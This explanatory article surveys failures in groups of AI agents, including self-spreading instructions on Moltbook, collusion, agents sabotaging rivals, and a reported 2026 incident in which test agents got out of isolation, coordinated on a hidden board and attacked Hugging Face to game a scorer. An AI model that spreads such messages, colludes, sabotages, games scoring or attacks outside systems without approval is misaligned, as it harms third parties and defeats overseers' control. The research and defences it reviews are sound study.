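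In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them was prompted to promote an idea by direct message. Another agent counted as infected if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. Benign ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread among most of the models tested. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents.

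Infected Gemini agents sometimes abandoned their work, wrote files to preserve the message and discussed isolating other agents that had not joined. In the most serious case, which occurred in one of 20 trials, they probed the settings of the cloud server they ran on. The message spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to convince the rest.

The second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Some prompts kept spreading for ten steps, but their content often changed. One that began by promoting American dominance ended as a remark that the agents depend on Linux computers. The prompts became milder as each agent reworded them, and they picked up parts of the agents' default instructions.

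The search found text that got around this problem by instructing each agent to copy it exactly, so the most durable of these ideas came to rely on the same word-for-word copying as the attacks of 2024.

### The epidemic threshold

Whether an instruction spreads widely depends on how many new cases each case produces. Suppose 40 agents read each infected post, and 4% of them obey it and repost it:

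new cases per case = 40 × 0.04 = 1.6

One case leads to an average of 1.6 cases in the first generation, 2.6 in the second, 4.1 in the third and about 110 in the tenth. If a warning halves compliance to 2%, each case produces 0.8 new ones, so the generations shrink and the outbreak ends after an average of five cases, including the first. The threshold between growth and decline is one new case per case.

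Chance also matters, especially early on. If each reader decides independently whether to obey, an instruction that produces an average of 1.6 new cases per case still has about a 35% chance of dying out, because the readers of the first few posts may all happen not to follow it.

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an idea spreads when agents have more than 1/p contacts, where p is the probability that an agent infects each contact. If p is 4%, the threshold is 25 contacts. A low infection rate therefore does not protect a platform where a single post can reach thousands of agents.

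*From Spark to Fire* gives a more general condition for networks in which agents can also drop an error:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that one agent's message makes a reader adopt the error, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, is a kind of average number of readers per agent that gives extra weight to well-connected agents. If every agent has five readers, ρ(A) equals 5.

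In the teams tested, estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, and estimates of δ from 0 to 0.025. Agents adopted errors readily and almost never dropped them, so even sparse connections were enough for errors to spread. However, the condition describes sustained growth and can miss errors that spread without it. In a chain where each agent passes work only to the next, for example, ρ(A) is zero, but an error still reaches the end if every agent passes it on.

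These formulas assume that each contact reaches an agent that doesn't yet have the message. In a real network, agents share many readers, and some readers already have it, so growth slows as the message spreads.

### Exposure, compliance and transmission on Moltbook

Estimating whether an instruction could spread on Moltbook requires knowing how many agents read harmful posts (exposure), act on them (compliance), and pass them on (transmission). The data are good on exposure but poor on compliance and transmission.

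*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. The model marked 18.28% as harmful, but most of these only as manipulative, the category on which it and human reviewers disagreed most. It marked 1.48% (3,378 posts) as malicious, a more dependable figure because a security specialist reviewed those posts by hand. The researchers sorted malicious content into 74 classes, including attempts to steal passwords, run commands on the owner's computer or install untrusted add-ons. Many harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions about how agents work, so an agent could come across them without looking for anything dangerous.

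In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks and found 15,915 matches, about 4% of the content. Of these, 61.5% were what they call API injection, which targets the interfaces that programs use to send each other commands. Another 31.9% were social engineering, or manipulation through persuasion and deceit, and only 3.7% were conventional prompt injection. These shares are rough because pattern matching can't reliably tell an attack from a post that quotes one as a warning.

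Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform rewards attacks, because attack posts had an average score of 309, six times the 51 of normal posts. Much of the difference comes from four posts that urged agents to free themselves from human control, which had 2.77 million points between them. Even if all 15,915 matches were separate posts, those four would account for at least 56% of the points that attack posts received. Without them, the average would be at most 136.

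Moltbook's early vote counts also seem too high to be genuine, and one post described a flaw in the voting system that would let an agent cast many votes at once, so the scores are poor evidence of what agents liked. Attack posts did receive about twice as many comments as other posts, which is a more modest sign of attention.

Of the replies to attack posts, 4.9% went along with them, 7.5% warned about them or reported them, and 17.0% treated them as a philosophical topic. The 4.9% can't be used in the threshold formula because it leaves out agents that read a post without replying, and because an agent that agrees in a comment may do nothing further.

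Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, published posts with a harmless link and counted the visits. In less than a week, the link had received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. In earlier laboratory tests, agents had mostly ignored posts that resembled simple prompt injections. They responded better to stories and open questions about how agents work, so the researchers wrote the real posts in that style. The researchers also upvoted the posts from their own accounts.

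One agent can use several internet addresses and several agents can share one, so the number of addresses can differ from the number of agents. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts, so the experiment's compliance rate is unknown. Agents routinely open links, and many that open one might refuse to hand over a password.

The evidence is weakest for transmission from one agent to another. Zenity gives three examples of other accounts that published variations of its posts, but doesn't report how many accounts did so. Repeated posts can also come from one owner with many accounts. Zhang and colleagues found the same cryptocurrency text posted 2,411 times under 136 names, apparently by a single operation.

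Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, examined whether political propaganda, which made up 1% of 673,127 posts, spread from posts to comments. Of the comments under propaganda posts, 6.6% were also political propaganda, compared with 2.1% under posts that were neither political nor propaganda. Some commenters may have imitated the posts, or political posts may attract political accounts. Most of the comments (69%) were neither political nor propaganda, and the researchers found little sign that commenters amplified the message.

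The data show that agents on Moltbook regularly encountered malicious instructions and that some could be led to take a small action. The data don't show a self-replicating instruction spreading from agent to agent.

### Slowing the spread

The easiest defence is to make agents less likely to comply. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Agents that already had a task or identity were also less susceptible than idle ones. They call the threat real but currently limited, since the prompts took considerable resources to develop and often failed on other models. They expect larger and more capable systems to test these protections more severely.

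Warnings work less well against false claims than against malicious instructions. When Yu and colleagues reminded agents to think independently and judge the evidence, acceptance of false claims fell only from 84.4% to 79.7%. This is probably because a warned agent can recognize an instruction to recruit other agents more easily than a false claim about a product, which looks like any other product claim.

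Making agents more resistant to false claims can also make them reject correct information. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples of agents resisting false stories. The share of its right answers that a coordinated group could overturn fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when its peers supported the right answer, the model now abandoned that answer 38.5% of the time, apparently because it had learned to contradict them. Adding examples of helpful peers to the training reduced that rate to 1.1%, and false stories still succeeded only 21.5% of the time.

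Once a claim has spread, correcting it works better than a general reminder. In Yu and colleagues' networks, publishing articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%. Sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 27.8%, and the share of claims that whole groups accepted fell from 81.5% to 10.9%. With a direct correction, agents don't have to find the right article among the false ones, but someone must first know that the claim is false.

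Another approach is to stop messages on the way. *From Spark to Fire* tests a program that sits between the agents and handles each message as follows:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims that it has already confirmed, which also shows where each one came from.
3. It blocks claims that contradict the record and returns them to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
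4. Depending on the setting, it checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or passes them on with a label.

Averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of attack, the finished work was free of the planted error in 89% of runs on the program's fastest setting and 94% on its strictest, compared with 32% when each agent was asked to review its own message. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens for each usable, uninfected result, the fastest 21,000, and self-review 13,000. The researchers built the knowledge base that the program checks against, so it may do less well where no such reference exists.

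The program had to block false claims to be effective. When it could only identify them, just 3.1% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no defence. Two rival guards, one that screened whole messages and one that controlled which agent could act next, blocked too much. They kept the error out of 76% to 79% of runs, but only 11% to 16% of runs produced a usable result.

A defence can also act on the agents instead of their messages. G-Safeguard looks for suspicious agents in the pattern of communication and cuts their connections. In tests reported in *INFA-Guard* (2026), it reduced the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously from 67.5% to 13.1% when the attack came through the agents' tools. Against misleading prompts on common-sense questions, the share fell only from 59.3% to 31.7%.

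## What other failures appear only in the group?

Agents' actions can also combine badly, even when nobody has planted a false claim or a malicious instruction. Agents that each behave well alone can jam a shared system, fight over it, or cooperate when they should compete.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Suppose a company tests each of its agents to make sure it can't leak customer records. One agent can read the records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send email but can't read the records. Each passes the test alone, but if the first can pass text to the second, together they can leak the records.

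*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a small example that checking each component can't guarantee a safe system. If a forbidden capability requires two others at once, two agents that each have one of them are safe separately but unsafe together. For example, leaking data may require both reading it and sending it. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs would miss the danger, because neither reading nor sending leads to a leak by itself. The proof doesn't show how often the problem arises.

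In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm came from the tasks in combination. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to test how agents behave together, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

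### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

| | Agents have the same goal | Agents' goals partly differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is wanted** | Miscoordination | Conflict |
| **Cooperation is unwanted** | Collusion | Collusion |

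In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it, but when the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

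Conflict here means any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. In GovSim, a test that Hammond and colleagues cite, agents share a resource such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced models kept it from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Making each agent loyal to its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners may want different things.

Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense, such as sellers keeping prices high for their customers.

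### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices as well as the same errors. Anthropic saw this when 30 agents started building a game at the same time. Each had to name its branch (a separate line of work on the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

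When many agents make the same decision about a scarce resource, they can disable a system. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

An agent that asks more often gets ahead only if the others don't do the same. The flooded queue is therefore a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, although no agent needed to intend harm. Something similar happened when Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

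Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different models. But it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Matching prices without private messages

In another experiment, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

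Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competition can also bring sellers to the same price. In the standard version of this game, competition pushes the price down to the wholesale cost. Recognising collusion without messages therefore requires looking at how far prices stay above that cost.

Hammond and colleagues describe how German petrol stations' margins rose after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The increase was 28% in markets with two competitors and 9% across all markets with any competition. These algorithms were much simpler than LLM agents.

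### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy had any information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its instructions, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a competitor's.

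The models differed more in how the conflict ended. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

A run that ends in a truce may still have involved force. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster.

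Agents that reach a truce may also fail the people who gave them instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find the fastest programming language. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their original instructions, although no human had approved the contest.

### Working together without getting in the way

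Newer models also did better on a shared software project, but partly by avoiding one another. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the finished program. The agents abandoned many changes after they conflicted with others.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes accepted while working on the same files. Every model produced bad games, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. The share of accepted changes therefore measures how well agents avoided collisions, not the quality of their joint work.

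Newer models also did better in Anthropic's tests with lying scouts and hidden facts. Anthropic doesn't compare models on identical choices, flooded queues or price matching, so those results don't show whether newer models are less prone to these failures.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents acting together without permission happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages on a shared board.

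METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

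The main motive for the attack was to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a shortcut to the flags, but a paper about ExploitGym led them to believe that the scorer would reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had. Hundreds of agents shared this false belief, which came from one document, and the consensus illusion helped cause the attack.

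Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One went ahead on the grounds that the task was "impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another that paused because nobody had asked it to attack an outside company. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

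Not every agent went along. Some left the board, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Others objected to a particular tactic but not to the attack. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first complied. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, though some reported their concerns to the message board.

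These agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. In a test after the incident, the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and warns that the model made mistakes and often described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

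A similar case suggests the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs that were meant to be separate.

### Did the group make its members worse?

The incident may have happened because contact with peers led agents to do things they would otherwise have refused, or because agents already inclined to cheat found one another.

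The agents on the board were not a random sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that agents were more likely to take part the longer they reasoned. It also found that probing of off-limits systems and serious unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model.

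The attack's rapid growth suggests that the messages mattered too. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them announced a breakthrough. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined. Their inclination to cheat is unlikely to have changed so much in a few hours.

But the announcement both showed agents that their peers were attacking and gave them a method that worked, so some may have joined only because the attack now looked useful. METR had a model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may leave out the influence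 of its peers.

Controlled experiments show that either reading can be right, depending on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly assigned each agent a peer that cheated, behaved honestly or stayed silent. The table shows the percentage of agents that then cheated.

| Model | Silent peer | Cheating peer | Honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 62.9 | 66.2 | 55.7 |
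| DeepSeek | 78.3 | 98.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen | 78.3 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

The average combines very different results across models. DeepSeek agents followed their peer both toward and away from cheating, and Qwen agents may have done so more weakly. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini agents cheated almost every time, whatever the peer did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this supports the view that the agents were already inclined to cheat, but it is weak evidence about the research model behind most of the attack.

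*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides stronger evidence of influence between agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The experiment used teams of coding agents. After an automated check accepted one cheat, other agents copied it, and in networks of 256 agents it spread from neighbour to neighbour. A prior inclination to cheat can't easily explain this, because the agents seldom cheated when working alone.

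Agents copied a cheat far more often when the shared record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected or contained no verdict. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations for the July attack by giving copies of one model the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation and randomly varying what each copy sees. The table shows how often agents would attack under each explanation.

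| What the agent sees | It would find its own way to attack | It needs a working method | It follows its peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| A working method, with no sign of peers | Often | Often | Rarely |
| The same method, and peers using it | Often | Often | Often |

The answer may be a mix of causes, and the differences between the rows would show how much each contributes. Random assignment is essential because the agents in July found the board on their own.

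Researchers could run a weaker test on the existing records by counting how many agents tried to attack outside systems before reading their first message from a peer, and how many did so afterwards. They would also need to compare these agents with others that had worked equally long without finding the board, because some agents took greater risks the longer they worked.

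## What can be repaired inside the group, and how can an illusion be detected?

An operator who controls what each agent reads, and when, can prevent some collective failures without any outside source of truth. The operator can also use that control to test whether the group's agreement is evidence of anything.

### Answering before discussing

In many debates the agents speak in turn, so the second agent reads a finished answer before working out its own. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, noticed that later agents often just improved the first agent's answer. They tried two remedies with groups of three Llama 3 agents on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning:

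- **Separate drafts:** every agent writes its own answer before it reads any other. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points.
- **Separate drafts and no conversation:** after drafting, agents see only one another's latest solutions. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points, from 58.3% to 65.7%.

Each agent has to write one extra draft. The drafts also record the agents' private judgments, and revealing these to the group can undo much of the harm, as it did for most models in PHANTOM-BENCH.

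In a similar approach, agents shared their reasoning but withheld their final answers. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the answers became more alike. Making the group larger does not solve the problem either. When YS varied the number of GPT-4o-mini agents, public conformity stayed between 55% and 65%.

### Voting or seeking consensus

Under a consensus rule, agents revise their answers until enough of them accept the same one. Under a voting rule, they discuss for a fixed time and then vote. Kaesberg and colleagues compared three consensus rules with four voting rules on six question sets. Consensus did better by an average of 2.8 points on the three sets that mainly test knowledge, while voting did better by 13.2 points on the three that mainly test reasoning.

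The second figure is less impressive than it looks because two thirds of it comes from a set of murder mysteries, on which voting led by 26.4 points. The 8-billion-parameter model apparently had trouble following the prompt there under the consensus rules, and the large gain did not appear with the 70-billion-parameter model. Voting led by only 0.2 points on StrategyQA. It led by 13.1 points overall on the remaining set, a reading test, but consensus was better at recognising questions that the passage didn't answer.

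Consensus groups also needed fewer rounds of discussion than voting groups, averaging 1.42 against 3.38. Under one voting rule, agents could approve as many answers as they liked, and they approved so many that 59% of groups never reached a decision.

In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern on 264 questions about whether a statute supports a legal claim. Consensus beat voting by three to four points with two larger models but lost by two to four points with two 8-billion-parameter models. They suggest that weak models give in too easily for consensus to be safe, but four models are limited evidence for a rule about size. With two of the four models, a vote over three separate answers beat both kinds of debate.

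Another option is to stop the discussion once the answers are concentrated enough. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, measure the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, where pᵢ is the share of agents that give answer i:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A group of n agents stops when the entropy H falls below H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)), where H_max is the entropy when every option is equally popular. With four options, H_max is 2 bits. Three agents therefore stop below 0.69 bits, so they continue debating after a 2–1 split (0.92 bits). Seven agents stop below 1.25 bits, so even a 4–3 split (0.99 bits) ends the debate.

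With seven agents and ten-option questions, this entropy-based stopping rule was slightly more accurate than the alternatives for most models and generally used fewer tokens than stopping at a majority. But entropy is also zero when all the agents agree on a wrong answer, so the rule stops the debate in that case too.

### Limiting who reads whom

If each agent reads messages from only a few others, an early mistake spreads more slowly and the prompts are shorter. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) found that these sparse debates could do better than fully connected ones while using less computation. Researchers later designed increasingly elaborate ways to choose which agents to connect.

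Complex methods for choosing which agents read each other may be unnecessary. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini each read the output of two peers. Picking the peers at random in every round gave 76.9% accuracy over five question sets, compared with 76.3% for both fixed neighbours and connections learned from training questions. Stopping after three rounds instead of fourteen gave 77.3% accuracy and used about a fifth of the tokens.

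Differences this small mean little, because the three-round version scored 43.3% on graduate-level science questions in one set of runs and 48.7% in another. Stopping early also sometimes hurt accuracy, with GPT-4.1 dropping from 96.0% to 91.3% on school mathematics. The main comparison shows that long discussions were mostly a waste of money, but it doesn't show that sparse connections protect a group from conformity, because it includes neither a fully connected debate nor a plain vote on the first answers.

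### Mixing model families and hiding names

Mixing model families can help, as it did for the jury of different models in mathematics, but a mixed group may still do no better than its best member. Bilgin and colleagues combined three small models in groups of seven, which scored 51.0% on ten-option questions. Qwen-2.5, the strongest of the three, scored 51.4% alone.

A mixed group can also divide into camps if its members know which developer made each model. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026, *LLMs Trust Their Own*) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect.

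The peers were always wrong in this experiment, so ignoring them counted as a success. A model that discounts outsiders would presumably do so even when they are right.

The easiest remedy is to hide which agent wrote each answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), this generally reduced changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right, but it also prevents agents from telling which peer is an expert. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels.

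### Assigning a dissenter

A single ally can make people much less likely to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people gave the majority's wrong answer about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person answered correctly.

Soffer and colleagues added one peer with the right answer and found no such effect. The table shows how often models adopted the majority's wrong answer, in per cent.

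| Wrong majority | No dissenter | Dissenter from the model's own group | Dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

A dissenter from the majority's group made almost no difference. When an outsider contradicted the model's own group, the model followed its group more often, even though the outsider was right.

These dissenters gave only an answer, and a dissenter that also gave arguments might do better. On the hidden profile tasks, telling one of four agents to dissent roughly doubled accuracy. But assigned dissent can be shallow. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for views they didn't hold. Telling every agent to be critical added only 1.1 points in Kaesberg and colleagues'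 tests.

A reviewer may work better if it hasn't read the discussion. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they wanted to change a group's final answer, those that had read the discussion challenged it less often, and on StrategyQA 60% less often. Agents also challenged 75% of planted wrong answers, but challenging a group's own answers did not improve accuracy.

In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), one agent proposes how to handle a question, another reviews the proposal, and a third settles any remaining disagreement. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with each round of review, up to three. The fixed roles may explain why discussion helped here, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

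### Leaving room for disagreement

A group doesn't always need a single decision. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones responding to several disasters on a 10 × 10 grid. In one version, the agents voted on a zone and all the drones went there. In the other, the agents talked but each chose its own zone. The drones contained 95.2% of serious disasters in time when choosing separately and 67.9% when voting.

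Most of this gap comes from sending every drone to the same place. Drones that chose at random covered 75.4%, more than those that voted. Drones that chose separately without discussion covered 84.3%, and talking before choosing separately added about 11 points. Coverage was highest when the drones' choices differed moderately, and lower when the choices were identical or too scattered.

Several drones can be in different places and all be right, but a bridge has only one opening date. When agents disagree on a factual question, the only benefit of leaving the disagreement unresolved is that it still serves as a warning.

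### DELIBERATIONBENCH

All these measures try to improve discussion. Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked whether discussion is worth having at all. Five inexpensive models each wrote a response to 270 questions, and the researchers compared four ways of producing a final response:

| Method | How it chooses | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single response | GPT-4o reads all five and picks one | 82.5% | 6,400 |
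| Structured debate | Agents defend the drafts, then GPT-4o picks a winner | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Blind ranking | GPT-4o-mini ranks the drafts without names | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring by criteria | GPT-4o-mini scores each draft | 0.6% | 8,346 |

But GPT-4o also decided which method won. It had already picked the best single response, so it was partly comparing its own choice with another model's. The debate, in which GPT-4o also made the final choice, did much better than the two methods in which GPT-4o-mini chose. We would expect this if the win rate largely measures agreement with GPT-4o's preferences.

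Kaushal and Singh repeated the judging with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which agreed with GPT-4o on 78.1% of the baseline's wins and 68.4% of all cases. If the baseline won 82.5% of those cases, the two judges agreed on only about 23% of the rest. The second judge's results therefore support the baseline's lead but not the other methods' exact scores.

The paper's results show that an elaborate debate can cost two and a half times as much without producing responses that GPT-4o prefers. They can't show that debate makes answers less accurate, because the paper doesn't report how often each method was correct, even though the benchmark has a reference answer for every question. GPT-4o is also stronger than the five models that wrote the responses, so part of the baseline's advantage may come from adding a better model. Scoring every method against the reference answers would show whether debate reduces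 accuracy, and using the same model to make every selection would help show how much of the advantage comes from the better model.

### Testing a group

An operator who wants to know what a group's agreement is worth can run four tests:

1. **Hide the peers.** Compare how often agents change their answers alone and with their peers' answers visible, as Hao and colleagues did.
2. **Count the effective votes.** Use the private answers to questions with known answers to measure how often the agents err together.
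3. **Plant a falsehood.** Give one agent a false claim to promote and see whether the others adopt it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests repeating this with an advocate for each option, and counting how often the others challenge the claim instead of elaborating on it.
4. **Swap the labels.** Change the order of the options, the names of the agents or the order in which they speak. None of these should affect the answer.

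The order of the answer options can strongly affect a model's majority answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer was right 50% of the time with the original order and 29% after shuffling, and it stayed the same across all orders for only 35% of the questions. The sample is small, but some of the model's apparent confidence came from a preference for certain letters.

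Ding's main analysis covers 265,000 answers, mostly to test whether one model's agreement with itself predicts accuracy, and finds that it does so only weakly. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. An agreement threshold that is tolerable for one model can therefore be useless for another. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling, since stopping once the answers agreed required 60% fewer samples with no more errors.

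For opinions that come in degrees, Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a further test. The operator starts the same group from different average opinions and compares where it ends up:

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

Here p is the opinion the model gives by itself, and κ measures how strongly p pulls the group. The group averages its members' starting opinions if κ is near 0, and ends at p regardless of where it started if κ is near 1.

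For example, Yang had groups of agents estimate how much of the Earth's surface is water. Qwen groups ended near the correct 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%, while DeepSeek groups stayed close to where they started. Yang's test counts a consensus as real when it comes from averaging, whether or not the answer is correct. It therefore classifies the DeepSeek groups' agreement on wrong answers as real and the Qwen groups' agreement on the right one as an artifact.

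Yang also found that the test must match the group's working conditions. DeepSeek was the model most influenced by a single neighbour's number, but its answers hardly changed when it read a group's written arguments. Claude was the least influenced by a single number, yet its groups converged after reading such arguments. The groups had only six to ten members.

### An invented diagnosis

Suppose an archive uses nine agents to choose between two possible opening dates for each old structure. After discussion, all nine agree in 85% of cases. To find out how reliable this agreement is, the archivist collects 200 structures whose dates are certain.

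She starts by hiding the peers. When the agents reconsider alone, they change 9% of their 1,800 answers. When they can read one another's answers, they change 23%, so the peers account for about 14 percentage points. She then compares the groups' verdicts:

| | Private answers | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 154 of 200 | 152 of 200 |
| All nine agree | 78 | 170 |
| All nine agree on the wrong date | 8 | 34 |
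| Error rate when all nine agree | 10% | 20% |

Discussion more than doubled the number of unanimous verdicts without making the majority more accurate, and it made a unanimous verdict twice as likely to be wrong.

Next, she finds that the errors in the private answers have an average correlation of 0.4. The nine agents are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent votes.

For the third test, she takes 40 structures that all nine agents dated correctly in private and replaces one agent with an advocate for the wrong date. The other eight all adopt the wrong date for 12 structures, compared with one structure when she repeats the discussions without an advocate.

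Finally, she swaps the order of the two dates and collects private answers again. Of the 78 unanimous verdicts, 70 stay the same, and 7 of those are wrong. The order of the dates explains a few of the verdicts but hardly any of the error rate.

The archivist drops the discussion and accepts a date only when all nine agents agree in private under both orders. This halves the error rate among accepted dates, but she now accepts dates for only 70 of the 200 cases instead of 170, which leaves her much more work. If 1,000 new structures resemble the test set, she can expect to accept about 350 dates, about 35 of them wrong. Because this estimate is based on only seven errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

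### Errors that every member shares

The archivist can estimate how many of the 350 dates are wrong, but she can't tell which ones. If all nine agents learned from the same misprint that the bridge opened in 1923, they will give that date in private and in public, in either order and under any name.

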